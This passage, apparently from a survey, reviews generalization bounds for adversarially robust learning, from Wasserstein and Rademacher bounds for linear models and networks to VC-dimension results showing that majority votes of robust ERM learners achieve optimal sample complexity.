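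*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends the exact bound on the ordinary risk to continuous losses on any compact space, including hinge losses, ReLU networks and data with discrete labels. The result excludes classes in which some loss is constant over the data. It requires a limit of order $1/\sqrt n$ on the average transport cost. For the Wasserstein distance of order 1, the cost is the distance, so the radius is also of order $1/\sqrt n$. For order 2, the cost is the squared distance, so the radius is of order $n^{-1/4}$, which is larger than the radius Azizian and colleagues need for smooth losses.

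Other papers extend risk bounds to a wider range of problems. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) gives confidence bounds for Wasserstein balls of any order and for risk measures other than expected loss. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) proves a bound with a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ that holds for all linear predictors of a chosen quantile.

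In these results the dimension no longer appears in the exponent of $n$, but it can remain in the constants. The theorem of Le and Malick requires $n>16(\alpha+\beta)^2/\rho_{\rm crit}^2$, where $\rho_{\rm crit}$ is the critical transport cost and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are explicit constants. $\alpha$ is at least 48 times the product of the largest loss and an entropy integral, which grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For the linear support vector machine with 784 inputs and norms at most 1, again excluding weights near zero, the integral is about 25 or more and $\alpha$ is at least 2,300. The critical cost cannot exceed 3, the largest distance between two labelled examples. The guarantee therefore applies only from around ten million examples, more than a hundred times the size of MNIST.

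## Risk bounds from the complexity of the worst-case loss

Bounds through Wasserstein balls replace the attacker with a stronger one, which makes them loose. A more direct method keeps the maximum over each attack set and measures the complexity of the worst-case losses $\ell_\varepsilon(h;z)$ themselves. For losses between 0 and 1, the standard argument shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

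$$R_\varepsilon(h)\le\hat R_\varepsilon(h)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The remaining task is to bound the Rademacher complexity $\mathrm{Rad}_n$. With two classes, the loss function itself causes no trouble. Suppose the loss is $\phi(yf(x))$, where $f(x)$ is the score, $yf(x)$ is the margin, and $\phi$ never rises as the margin grows. The worst input is then the one with the smallest margin:

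$$\max_{x'\in A(x)}\phi(yf(x'))=\phi\Big(\min_{x'\in A(x)}yf(x')\Big).$$

If $\phi$ is $L$-Lipschitz, applying it multiplies the complexity by at most $L$, so bounding the complexity of the worst-case margins is enough.

### The linear case

Let $f(x)=w\cdot x$, and let the attacker change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. Changing coordinate $j$ by $s_j$ changes the margin by $y\,w_js_j$, so the attacker does best to choose $s_j=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_j|$. The coordinates do not interact, and the total is

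$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}y\,w\cdot x'=y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights.

Khim and Loh (2018) show in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* that the worst attack of radius $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_r$ norm lowers the margin of a linear classifier with weights $w$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}$, where $1/r+1/r^*=1$. For example, a vector of 784 weights of 1/28 each has Euclidean length 1, but its absolute weights add up to 28. An attacker who can change each input coordinate by up to 0.1 can therefore lower the margin by 2.8, while one who can move the input only a Euclidean distance of 0.1 can lower it by 0.1. With the hinge loss, robust ERM is a convex problem, because the attack only adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}$ inside the maximum.

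### Where the dimension enters

Consider all linear rules with $\|w\|_p\le W$. Write $\mathrm{Rad}(F)$ for the complexity of their ordinary scores and $\mathrm{Rad}(F_\varepsilon)$ for that of their worst-case margins. For coordinate-wise attacks, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, state that

$$\max\Big\{\mathrm{Rad}(F),\ \frac{c\,\varepsilon Wd^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}\le\mathrm{Rad}(F_\varepsilon)\le\mathrm{Rad}(F)+\frac{\varepsilon Wd^{1/q}}{\sqrt n},$$

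where $1/p+1/q=1$ and $c$ is a universal constant. For a limit on Euclidean length, $p=2$ and the attack term grows like $\sqrt d$.

The closed form shows why. Substituting it into the definition of Rademacher complexity gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}(F_\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|w\|_p\le W}\big\{w\cdot u-\varepsilon v\|w\|_1\big\},\qquad u=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i,\quad v=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i.$$

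The attack subtracts the same amount from every example's margin, so the second term involves the average $v$ of the coin flips but not the data. This average is typically of size $1/\sqrt n$. When it is negative, the second term is largest when $\|w\|_1$ takes its maximum value, $Wd^{1/q}$. Bounding the two terms separately gives the upper bound.

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) proves the lower bound by symmetry. Flipping every Rademacher sign leaves the expectation unchanged, and so does replacing $w$ by $-w$. Averaging suitable pairs of the resulting expressions cancels either the attack term or the data term, so $\mathrm{Rad}(F_\varepsilon)$ is at least as large as each term alone. This proves the bound of Yin and colleagues without their exact formula for the supremum, a formula that fails when $\varepsilon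 v$ is larger than some coordinate of $u$ in absolute value.

Awasthi and colleagues also extend the result to $\ell_r$ attacks, where the attack term is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\max\big(1,\,d^{\,1-1/r-1/p}\big),$$

and at least this amount divided by $\sqrt2$. The dimension disappears exactly when $1/r+1/p\ge1$. Under a Euclidean attack, a limit on Euclidean length is enough. Under a coordinate-wise attack, only a limit on the sum of absolute weights ($p=1$) removes the dimension.

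The $\ell_1$ limit works by excluding the rules that cause the problem. The class includes the vector of 784 equal weights only if $W$ is at least 28, and at $W=28$ the attack term is as large as it was for all rules of length 1. The limit therefore helps only when a rule that relies on few inputs classifies well.

Khim and Loh bound the Euclidean length of $w$ by $M_2$ and its dual norm separately by $M_q$, and their attack term is $\varepsilon M_q/(2\sqrt n)$. This term can grow with the dimension, because $M_q$ can be as large as $\sqrt d\,M_2$. The two papers from 2018 seem to disagree because Khim and Loh's bound does not show this dependence explicitly. Khim and Loh conclude that attacks have a limited effect on generalisation, while Yin and colleagues call the dimension dependence unavoidable.

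If pixels lie between 0 and 1, an image of $d$ pixels can have length $\sqrt d$, so the usual bound on $\mathrm{Rad}(F)$ also grows like $\sqrt d$. For 784 pixels, weight vectors of length at most 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that bound is $28/\sqrt n$, and the attack adds only $1.4/\sqrt n$.

Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by resizing MNIST digits to 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels while keeping each image's Euclidean norm fixed. They adversarially trained linear classifiers on 1,000 images, and the gap between training and test error under attack grew with the number of pixels. However, quadrupling the number of pixels halves their values while $\varepsilon$ stays the same, so the attack doubles in size relative to the pixel values. In other experiments, an $\ell_1$ penalty narrowed the gap for linear classifiers and for a four-layer network. A penalty can also narrow the gap by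 raising the training error, so a smaller gap does not by itself mean a lower adversarial risk.

### An excess-risk bound for robust ERM

To turn the linear bound into an excess-risk bound, take the ramp loss $\phi(t)=\min(1,\max(0,1-t/\gamma))$, which is $1/\gamma$-Lipschitz. Let inputs have length at most $r_x$ and weights length at most $W$, and let the attack be coordinate-wise. The complexity bound controls the deviation for the robust ERM rule $\hat h$, and Hoeffding's inequality controls the one for the best rule in the class, $h_0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

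$$R_\varepsilon(\hat h)-R_\varepsilon(h_0)\le\frac{W}{\gamma\sqrt n}\big(2r_x+\varepsilon\sqrt d\big)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The benchmark is the lowest adversarial ramp risk in the class. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, with $r_x=28$, $W=\gamma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is $0.229+0.011+0.011\approx0.25$. The bound is informative if some rule with a weight vector of length 1 keeps a margin near 1 on most images even under attack. If the weight vector must be ten times as long, the bound exceeds 1.

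Khim and Loh also bound the adversarial hinge risk in terms of the ordinary training loss. Their attack penalty is $\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}$ times the share of training examples whose worst-case margin is below 1. The corresponding penalty from a Wasserstein ball is the full $\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}$, even if every training example has a worst-case margin of at least 1.

### Why networks are harder

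*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites robust accuracies of around 80% on training images and 60% on test images for networks trained with recent methods. A useful theory would explain this gap, but the argument for linear models does not apply to deep networks.

A network with one hidden layer computes $f(x)=\sum_ju_j\,\rho(w_j\cdot x)$, where $\rho(t)=\max(0,t)$ and the output weights satisfy $\sum_j|u_j|\le\Lambda$. Without an attack, one can bound its complexity layer by layer. The score is linear in the output weights, so the network fits random signs at most $\Lambda$ times as well as its best single unit. The contraction step then removes $\rho$ and leaves a linear rule. Deeper networks need the same steps once per layer.

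Under attack, the worst input depends on all the weights. The minimum of a sum of units is not the sum of their minima, so the argument can no longer reduce the network to one unit. The contraction step also fails because it requires a single number per example, while the worst case depends on a unit's values across the whole attack set.

For example, a network with the two units $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$ and output weights of 1 computes $|x|$. For a negative example at 0 and $\varepsilon=1$, the attacker wants a high score and can raise it to 1 by moving the input to 1 or −1. If the attacker could perturb each unit's input separately, both units would output 1 and the score would be 2.

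Khim and Loh's tree transform allows these separate perturbations, one for each path through the network, so a network with two hidden layers of two units each has four. Each perturbation acts on a linear function, so the closed form applies and the layer-by-layer argument works again. Apart from the norms of the weight matrices, the bound grows only with the square root of the depth. The drawback is that the training term in the bound is the loss against an attacker who can send different inputs through different paths.

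Yin and colleagues use another upper bound on the attack, a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the attacker's problem with a larger convex one solvable in polynomial time. Their result covers coordinate-wise attacks on networks with one hidden layer. Its attack term has no explicit dimension factor if the sum of the absolute first-layer weights is bounded. But even with inputs of length 1, margin 1 and every norm limit equal to 1, the complexity term for 60,000 examples of 784 pixels is about 56. The attack contributes less than 0.001 of this, so the looseness comes from the bound for ordinary networks.

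*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* objects that results of this kind cannot bound the gap between adversarial training risk and adversarial risk. They do bound the adversarial risk, but by the training value of a larger loss. Robust ERM does not minimise that loss, so these results do not give an excess-risk bound for robust ERM.

Awasthi and colleagues bound the original worst-case loss for networks with one hidden layer. For $m$ hidden units, their bound contains the factor $1+\sqrt{d(m+1)\log36}$, which is roughly the square root of the number of weights. They also propose replacing this factor with a count of activation patterns. A pattern records which units are on, off or exactly at zero at each example's worst input. Under further assumptions, they bound the number of patterns by $m^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. This bound does not depend on $d$, but its exponent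 is of order 100 at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

Some dependence on dimension is unavoidable for broad classes of networks. Yin and colleagues prove that if the only constraint is a limit $s$ on the product of the layers' spectral norms (the largest factors by which they can stretch a vector), the complexity under a coordinate-wise attack is at least a constant times $s\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$. The upper bound they cite for the case without an attack depends on dimension only logarithmically, but it also assumes a limit on a second norm of each layer. The lower bound concerns the largest deviation in the class, so it does not rule out a better guarantee for the network that training finds.

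### Covering the attack sets

Using covering numbers avoids the layer-by-layer argument. If two loss functions differ by at most $\eta$ everywhere on an attack set, their maxima over that set also differ by at most $\eta$. So if a finite collection of functions approximates the ordinary losses to within $\eta$ throughout the attack sets, the maxima of those functions approximate the worst-case losses to within $\eta$. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) uses this kind of comparison for a regularised form of the order-infinity problem.

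Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, bound the adversarial risk by its empirical value plus terms for the complexity of the function class and of the attack set. They say that all earlier bounds applied only to attacks that add a perturbation to the input, whereas theirs also allow other alterations. Their results cover linear models and deep networks with several classes. For smooth losses, they also obtain what they describe as the first bounds for adversarial deep learning with a rate faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

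This generality loosens the bound, because the cover must be accurate at many more points. A grid with ten values per pixel puts $10^{784}$ points in each attack set. For linear rules of bounded norm, the logarithm of the covering number grows with the logarithm of the number of points. The latter is about 11 for 60,000 examples and rises to about 1,800 with the grid. The final bound contains the square root of the logarithm of the covering number, so a factor of order $\sqrt d$ returns. For networks, *Bridging the Gap* (2024) identifies the covering number of the worst-case losses as the main difficulty.

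Researchers have since applied the method to other models. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (2025) bounds the complexity of multiclass quantum classifiers. It swaps the order of the minimums over rival classes and perturbed inputs, so that the attack on each rival class becomes a separate problem, and then uses covering numbers.

### Numerical size of the bounds

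The table compares four bounds for 60,000 examples, each with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ per pixel and $\gamma=1$. Each weight vector has length at most 1, and the ten classes are equally common. The networks have 100 hidden units and output weights whose absolute values sum to 1. A bound with a complexity term above 1 is uninformative, because the loss never exceeds 1.

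| Model and bound | Complexity term | Examples needed to bring it to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, two classes (Awasthi and colleagues) | 0.24 | 3,500 |
| Linear, ten classes (Yin and colleagues) | 8.0 | 3.8 million |
| One hidden layer, tree transform (Khim and Loh) | 5.0 | 1.5 million |
| One hidden layer, direct (Awasthi and colleagues) | 134 | 1.1 billion |

Only the bound for two-class linear rules is informative at this sample size. The attack contributes just 0.7 of the 8.0 for ten classes and 0.05 of the 5.0 for the tree transform, so it is not the main reason those bounds are uninformative. The tree bound multiplies the norms of all the layers, so it gets worse for deeper networks unless their norms are small.

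### Localised bounds for nearly low-rank data

Real inputs often vary mainly in a few directions, so learning can be easier than the number of coordinates suggests. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves a margin bound that depends on the trace of a local sensitivity matrix rather than on the dimension of the embedding, the vector that represents an input. The trace is at most the matrix's rank times its largest eigenvalue. If a few inputs are unusually sensitive, a variant of the bound moves them into a separate error term.

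In *Tail-Weight Control and Localized Generalization in Nearly Low-Rank Adversarial Classification*, Wang, Wang and Chen (2026) obtain a faster rate for linear rules under Euclidean attacks. In their model, $r$ coordinates carry a signal with Gaussian noise, and $k$ other coordinates contain only independent noise of variance $\tau^2$. The learner uses the ramp loss and weights of length at most $B$, and does not know which coordinates carry the signal.

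Their uniform bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ depends on the average squared length of the inputs. Adding $k$ noise coordinates with standard deviation $\tau$ increases this average by $\tau^2k$, so $n^2$ coordinates with standard deviation $1/n$ increase it by only 1.

Restricting robust ERM to weights $w$ of length exactly $B$ improves the bound further. The restriction does not raise the minimum loss, because multiplying $w$ by a factor above 1 never raises the ramp loss. Positive margins grow, and an example with a margin of zero or less already has loss 1. The attack then subtracts the same amount, $\varepsilon B$, from every margin of every rule, which adds nothing to the complexity.

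The remaining step restricts attention to rules near the best one, $w_0$. Wang and colleagues assume that the signal coordinates have equal, independent noise and that the signal is strong enough relative to the attack. They prove that near the optimum the excess risk is at least a constant times the squared distance from $w_0$. Rules with excess risk at most $s$ thus lie within a distance of order $\sqrt s$, and the complexity of this neighbourhood is at most $K\sqrt{s/n}$ for some constant $K$. Sampling error can make robust ERM prefer a rule with excess risk $s$ only if $s$ is at most of order $K\sqrt{s/n}$, which means that $s$ is at most of order $K^2/n$. The full bound has order

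$$\frac{r+\tau^2k+\log\big((1+\log n)/\delta\big)}{n}.$$

This result applies when the uniform bound is small enough to guarantee that the learned rule is near $w_0$. Another version does not need this condition but has worse constants.

In simulations with one signal coordinate, 32 noise coordinates and $\varepsilon=0.25$, Wang and colleagues compared both bounds with the excess ramp risk of the fitted rule, averaged over 20 samples:

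| Examples | Measured excess risk | Uniform bound | Localised bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.003268 | 1 | not applicable |
| 512 | 0.000742 | 0.554 | not applicable |
| 2,048 | 0.000218 | 0.277 | not applicable |
| 8,192 | 0.000051 | 0.138 | 1.153 |

The best possible ramp risk in this model is 0.115, so with 8,192 examples the uniform bound guarantees a risk of at most about 0.25. This is informative, although the bound on the excess risk is about 2,700 times the measured value. The localised bound describes the measured decline better, since quadrupling the sample cuts the excess risk roughly fourfold. But its constants are so large that, by the paper's formulas, it becomes tighter than the uniform bound only at nearly 600,000 examples. Both bounds also depend on facts about the population that a learner with real data would not have.

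The simulations support the focus on total noise. With $\tau$ fixed, raising the number of noise coordinates from 8 to 512 increased the excess risk from 0.0002 to 0.0116. When Wang and colleagues kept $\tau^2k$ fixed instead, the excess risk stayed between 0.0008 and 0.0009.

They also tested a much simpler rule, which averages the vectors $y_ix_i$ and rescales the result to length $B$. In all 80 trials across the four sample sizes, robust ERM had a lower training risk than this rule but a higher population risk. At 512 examples, the excess risk of robust ERM was 0.00074, compared with 0.00003 for the averaging rule, because robust ERM put more weight on the noise coordinates to fit the sample.

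## What can be learned without assumptions on the data

The risk bounds so far rely on assumptions such as a limit on the weights, a smooth loss or a model of the data. Learning theory also studies guarantees that hold for every data distribution, with errors counted directly and no limit on norms. Without an attack, the number of examples needed for such a guarantee depends on a single property of the hypothesis class, its VC dimension. In 2026, two papers showed that the VC dimension also determines the number needed in the worst case over attacks. Robust ERM alone does not achieve this number, but a majority vote over many classifiers trained by robust ERM does.

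### VC dimension and types of learner

A class shatters a set of points if its hypotheses can label them in every possible way. The VC dimension $v$ of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters. The thresholds "predict positive above $t$" have $v=1$, because they can give one point either label but can never label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. Linear rules with an intercept on $d$ inputs have $v=d+1$.

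The dual VC dimension $v^*$ swaps the roles of points and hypotheses. It is the largest number of hypotheses for which every pattern of labels occurs at some point. Thresholds have $v^*=1$, because no point is above the higher of two thresholds but below the lower one. In general $v^*$ is at most $2^{v+1}-1$, and some classes reach this value. For linear rules, $v^*$ is of the same order as $v$.

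In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in the class has adversarial risk 0. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, and the learner aims for an adversarial risk close to the best in the class. A proper learner must output a hypothesis from the class, while an improper learner may output any rule, such as a majority vote of several hypotheses.

Without an attack, ordinary empirical risk minimisation is a proper learner for every class with finite $v$. Up to logarithmic factors, its risk is of order $v/n$ in the realizable setting, and its excess risk is of order $\sqrt{v/n}$ in the agnostic setting.

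### A class that no proper learner can learn

Robust ERM has a similar guarantee if the worst-case losses of the class also have finite VC dimension. However, *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that this dimension can be infinite when $v=1$, and that every proper learner can then fail.

Their construction starts with $m$ points whose attack sets are disjoint balls. For each subset of the points, one hypothesis labels everything positive except one location in the attack set of each point in the subset. We call these locations the weak spots of the hypothesis. None of them is one of the $m$ points, and no two hypotheses share a weak spot.

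This class cannot shatter two locations. To do so, it would need a hypothesis that labels both negative, so both would be weak spots of that hypothesis. Every other hypothesis would then label both positive, so none could give them different labels. The worst-case losses, however, shatter all $m$ points if every point has a positive label, because for any subset there is a hypothesis that the attacker can defeat on exactly that subset.

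Montasser and colleagues defeat a learner that sees $n$ examples by taking $m=3n$ and keeping only the hypotheses with $n$ weak spots. The data are uniform over $2n$ of the points, all positive, but the learner does not know which $2n$. The hypothesis whose weak spots are the other $n$ points has adversarial risk 0. A proper learner must output a hypothesis with $n$ weak spots. It can keep these away from the points it has seen, but at least half of the unseen points belong to the distribution. On average, the attacker can therefore defeat the output on at least $n/2$ of the $2n$ points, so the average adversarial risk is at least 1/4.

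Combining these constructions for every $n$ gives a single class with $v=1$ that no proper learner can learn under attack from any number of examples. The rule "always positive" has adversarial risk 0 on all of these distributions, but it is outside the class. The hypotheses are artificial, and Montasser and colleagues leave open whether practical classes, such as neural networks with a given architecture, have the same problem.

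### An improper learner based on boosting

The same paper proved that an improper learner can learn every class with finite $v$, whatever the attack sets are. In the realizable setting, this learner runs robust ERM on every group of about $v$ training examples. It then looks for a majority vote of the resulting hypotheses that is correct at every location the attacker can reach from the training set.

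There may be infinitely many such locations, but the learner can treat two of them as one case if they have the same correct label and no hypothesis in the collection distinguishes them. The number of cases is then at most $(e^2n/v)^{vv^*}$. Boosting builds a majority vote by repeatedly increasing the weight of the cases that earlier hypotheses got wrong. On each case, at least 5/9 of the hypotheses in the vote are correct, and some selection of about $v^*$ of them still has a correct majority everywhere.

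The final rule depends on only $k$ training examples, where $k$ is of order $vv^*$, but it classifies all $n$ correctly under attack. The other $n-k$ examples therefore work like a test set. A union bound over the possible choices of $k$ examples shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the adversarial risk is at most

$$\frac{k\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-k}.$$

For $v=10$, the dual dimension can be as large as 2,047, so $k$ can be of order 20,000. The learner also needs on the order of $n^v$ calls to robust ERM.

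### The optimal learner for a given attack

A finite VC dimension is sufficient for learning under attack but not necessary. If the attacker can replace any input with any other, only the two constant rules can be robust. In the realizable setting, one example is then enough to choose between them, even if the class contains every possible function. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, therefore looked for a learner that is optimal for each combination of class and attack sets.

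At test time, the learner has $n-1$ training examples and must label a location $z$, which may be an altered input. The label is in doubt if $z$ could come from either a positive or a negative example, each compatible with the training set. The global one-inclusion graph contains all such conflicts. Its vertices are the datasets of $n$ examples that some hypothesis classifies correctly under every attack. An edge joins two datasets that differ in one example if the two versions of that example have opposite labels and the attacker can move both to the same $z$.

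Directing an edge means choosing a label for $z$. Within each dataset, the examples with outgoing edges are those on which the learner could fail if they were missing from its training set. If no dataset has more than $k$ such examples, the expected adversarial risk is at most $k/n$. The learner directs the edges to minimize the largest number of such examples in any dataset. With $2n-1$ examples, its worst expected adversarial risk over realizable distributions is at most four times the lowest that any learner can guarantee with $n$ examples.

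The graph also yields a dimension that is finite exactly when learning under attack is possible. It is the largest $n$ for which, in some finite part of the graph, every way of directing the edges leaves some dataset with at least $n/3$ outgoing examples. The required sample size is proportional to this dimension, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that the dimension is at most a constant times $v$, but the best general bound at the time was of order $vv^*$.

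Their learner uses the attack sets of all possible inputs, whereas robust ERM and the boosting learner use only those of the training examples. This can make a large difference. Suppose the inputs come in pairs, one positive and one negative, with a location between them, and a coin flip for each pair decides which of the two inputs the attacker can move there. A learner that knows all the attack sets can label the middle locations without any data. A learner that knows only the attack sets of its training examples has to guess for pairs that don't appear in the training data, and for some outcome of the coin flips its adversarial risk is at least 1/6. The class here can label the middle locations in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite.

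### Voting over random subsamples

In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved the conjecture and removed $v^*$ from the sample size. Bagging is a standard method that trains on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. In each round, Montasser's learner picks a length $t$ between $n/4$ and $n-1$, draws $t$ examples with replacement from the first $t$, and runs robust ERM on them. It needs about $v^*+\log(1/\delta)$ rounds. In the realizable setting, the vote then has adversarial risk at most

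$$C\,\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ is a universal constant.

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same rate in September 2026, and also obtained the optimal rate in the agnostic setting. They run robust ERM on each of the $2^n$ subsets of the training examples and take a majority vote. They disclose that their main technical ideas came from working with the AI models ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

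These rates match those of ordinary learning up to a constant factor. No learner can do better for all attack sets at once, because an attack set may contain only $x$ itself, in which case the problem is ordinary learning. The rates compared are for the worst data distribution in each setting. On a particular distribution, learning under attack can still take many more examples than ordinary learning.

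### Why the vote succeeds where one minimiser fails

Let $f_S$ be the output of robust ERM on a random sample $S$. Its expected adversarial risk is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\sup_{x'\in A(x)}\mathbf 1\{f_S(x')\ne y\}\Big].$$

The supremum is inside the expectation over $S$, so the attacker chooses $x'$ after seeing the trained classifier. Montasser instead bounds a quantity with the supremum outside:

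$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x'\in A(x)}\Pr_S\big(f_S(x')\ne y\big)\Big].$$

Here the attacker has to choose one $x'$ that works against many classifiers trained on different samples. A majority vote over these classifiers errs at $x'$ only if at least half of them do, so its adversarial risk is at most twice this quantity.

The second expression is small because the attacker's choice for each input, $\varphi(x)$, does not depend on $S$. Replacing every $x$ with $\varphi(x)$ therefore gives an ordinary learning problem. The rules $h(\varphi(x))$ have VC dimension at most $v$, and in the realizable setting robust ERM makes no errors on the altered training inputs. Classical theory then bounds its expected error by order $v/n$, up to a logarithmic factor that Montasser removes with a sharper bound. This argument fails for the first expression because $\varphi$ would depend on $S$.

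In the class with private weak spots, only one hypothesis errs at any given weak spot. A majority vote among the hypotheses that robust ERM chooses from independent samples of size $n$ therefore errs there only if that hypothesis wins a majority. Robust ERM can choose a hypothesis with adversarial risk $q$ only if the sample contains none of the points where it is vulnerable. The probability of such a sample is $(1-q)^n$, which exceeds 1/2 only if $q$ is below about $0.7/n$. The attacker can therefore defeat the vote on at most one of the $2n$ points, whereas on the worst such distribution it can defeat a single robust ERM on at least $n/2$ of them on average.

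### The counting proof

In practice, a learner has only one sample and must create the variety by resampling it. Hanneke and Shaeiri analyse their vote by leaving out one example at a time. In the realizable setting, they show that at most $60v$ of the $n$ examples can produce a mistake when left out.

For each subset $B$ of the training examples, let $h_B$ be the output of robust ERM on $B$. When the learner leaves out example $i$, it takes the vote of the classifiers $h_B$ over all subsets $B$ that do not contain $i$. Suppose that, for $q$ of the left-out examples, the attacker can move $x_i$ to a point $z_i$ in its attack set where this vote is wrong.

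The first step shows that many subsets make many errors. Half of all subsets omit $i$, and at least half of those err at $z_i$, so at least a quarter of all subsets err there. The average number of errors per subset, over the $q$ locations, is therefore at least $q/4$. At least 1/16 of all subsets must then err at $q/5$ or more locations, since otherwise the average would be below $q/4$.

The second step shows that these errors cannot be spread over many different patterns. A class with VC dimension $v\ge1$ can produce at most $(eq/v)^v$ patterns of right and wrong answers at $q\ge v$ locations, a result known as Sauer's lemma. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from a fraction of at least

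$$\frac{1}{16}\Big(\frac{v}{eq}\Big)^v$$

of all subsets.

But a subset that contains example $i$ cannot err at $z_i$, because robust ERM classifies its own training examples correctly throughout their attack sets. All the subsets that share this pattern must therefore omit the same $q/5$ or more examples. Each omission has probability 1/2, so at most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets can do this. Comparing the two fractions gives

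$$2^{q/5}\le16\Big(\frac{eq}{v}\Big)^v.$$

For fixed $v$, the left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only polynomially. At $q=60v$ the left side is already larger, so $q$ must be below $60v$. For example, when $v=1$ and $q=60$, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610.

A new example is statistically no different from a left-out one, so the bound on mistakes also gives a bound on risk. Applied to $n+1$ examples, it shows that the expected adversarial risk of a vote trained on $n$ is at most $60v/(n+1)$. For $v=10$ and 60,000 examples, this is 0.01. For linear rules on 784 pixels, $v=785$ and the bound with the same number of examples is 0.785, which is worse than the risk of always predicting the more common label. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 471,000 examples. Unlike the norm-based bounds, this bound requires no limit on weights or inputs.

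Hanneke and Shaeiri get a high-probability bound by computing a separate vote using the first $t$ examples, for every $t$ from about $n/4$ to $n-1$, and taking a majority of these votes. The final rule can fail on an example only if at least half of the separate votes fail on it, so its risk is at most twice their average risk.

The counting argument also shows that a proper learner is enough for some classes. The projection number of a class is the smallest $k\ge2$ such that, for any finite collection of its hypotheses, some hypothesis in the class agrees with the majority wherever fewer than $1/k$ of the collection dissent. If this number is finite, a proper learner can replace the vote with that hypothesis, and its adversarial risk is of order $(kv\log k+\log(1/\delta))/n$. The combined class of weak spots has no finite projection number. For any $k$, the same construction gives $k+1$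 hypotheses of which at most one dissents at any location in the attack sets, but no single hypothesis in the class agrees with the majority at all of these locations.

### The agnostic setting

If no hypothesis has adversarial risk 0, robust ERM may err even on examples in the subset it was trained on, so the counting argument no longer applies. For this case, Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the share of subsets whose classifiers predict positive at each location, instead of reducing it to a majority label. They average these shares over training sets of different sizes and use a separate third of the data to choose the cutoff between positive and negative.

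Their proof compares the examples in a random subset with those outside it. On the examples inside, robust ERM makes no more errors than any other hypothesis in the class. A Rademacher bound then limits how many more errors it can make on the examples outside, at locations fixed before drawing the subset. With $R^*$ for the lowest adversarial risk in the class, the final rule has risk at most

$$R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(v+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

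with probability at least $1-\delta$. The excess is of order $v/n$ when $R^*=0$ and at most of order $\sqrt{v/n}$ otherwise. Montasser also derives an agnostic bound, by boosting the realizable learner, but it contains an extra factor of $\log n$.

### The number of calls to robust ERM

A vote over all $2^n$ subsets is impossible to compute for realistic sample sizes, so the learner must estimate it from randomly chosen subsets. The estimate must be accurate at every location the attacker might choose. Uniform convergence over locations depends on the dual VC dimension $v^*$, and about $v^*$ subsets are enough for a fixed level of confidence. The runs on different subsets are independent, so the learner can do them in parallel, whereas boosting must proceed in sequence.

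Montasser proves that this number of calls is unavoidable in general. For every $v$ and every sample size, there are classes with $v^*=2^{v+1}-1$ on which any learner limited to $v^*-1$ calls fails. With probability at least 1/3, its adversarial risk exceeds 1/5, even though some hypothesis in the class has risk 0. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a majority vote of three empirical risk minimisers achieves the optimal rate.

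The case $v=1$ and $v^*=3$ shows how the lower bound works. After two calls, the learner has two hypotheses, $f_1$ and $f_2$. By construction, $f_1$ predicts negative and $f_2$ predicts positive at two locations, one truly positive and one truly negative. Every other hypothesis, including the one with zero risk, labels both correctly. Since $f_1$ and $f_2$ each make the same prediction at both locations, the learner cannot tell the locations apart by combining those predictions. More training examples don't help, because the construction has so many copies of these locations, each arranged at random, that most never appear in the sample. For larger $v$, the same argument works for any $v^*-1$ hypotheses.

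The number of calls is manageable for linear rules, where $v^*$ is of the same order as $v$, but it can reach two million for a class with $v=20$.

### Exact minimisation and fixed attack sets

The theorems also assume that every call to robust ERM returns an exact minimiser. In the realizable setting, this means a hypothesis that is correct at every point of every attack set in the subsample. The counting proof depends on this, because if a hypothesis trained on a subset containing example $i$ could still err at $z_i$, several hypotheses could err there without their subsets all omitting example $i$. Adversarial training of a neural network only approximates robust ERM. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting over adversarially trained networks might improve their robustness on new data, but leave the question open.

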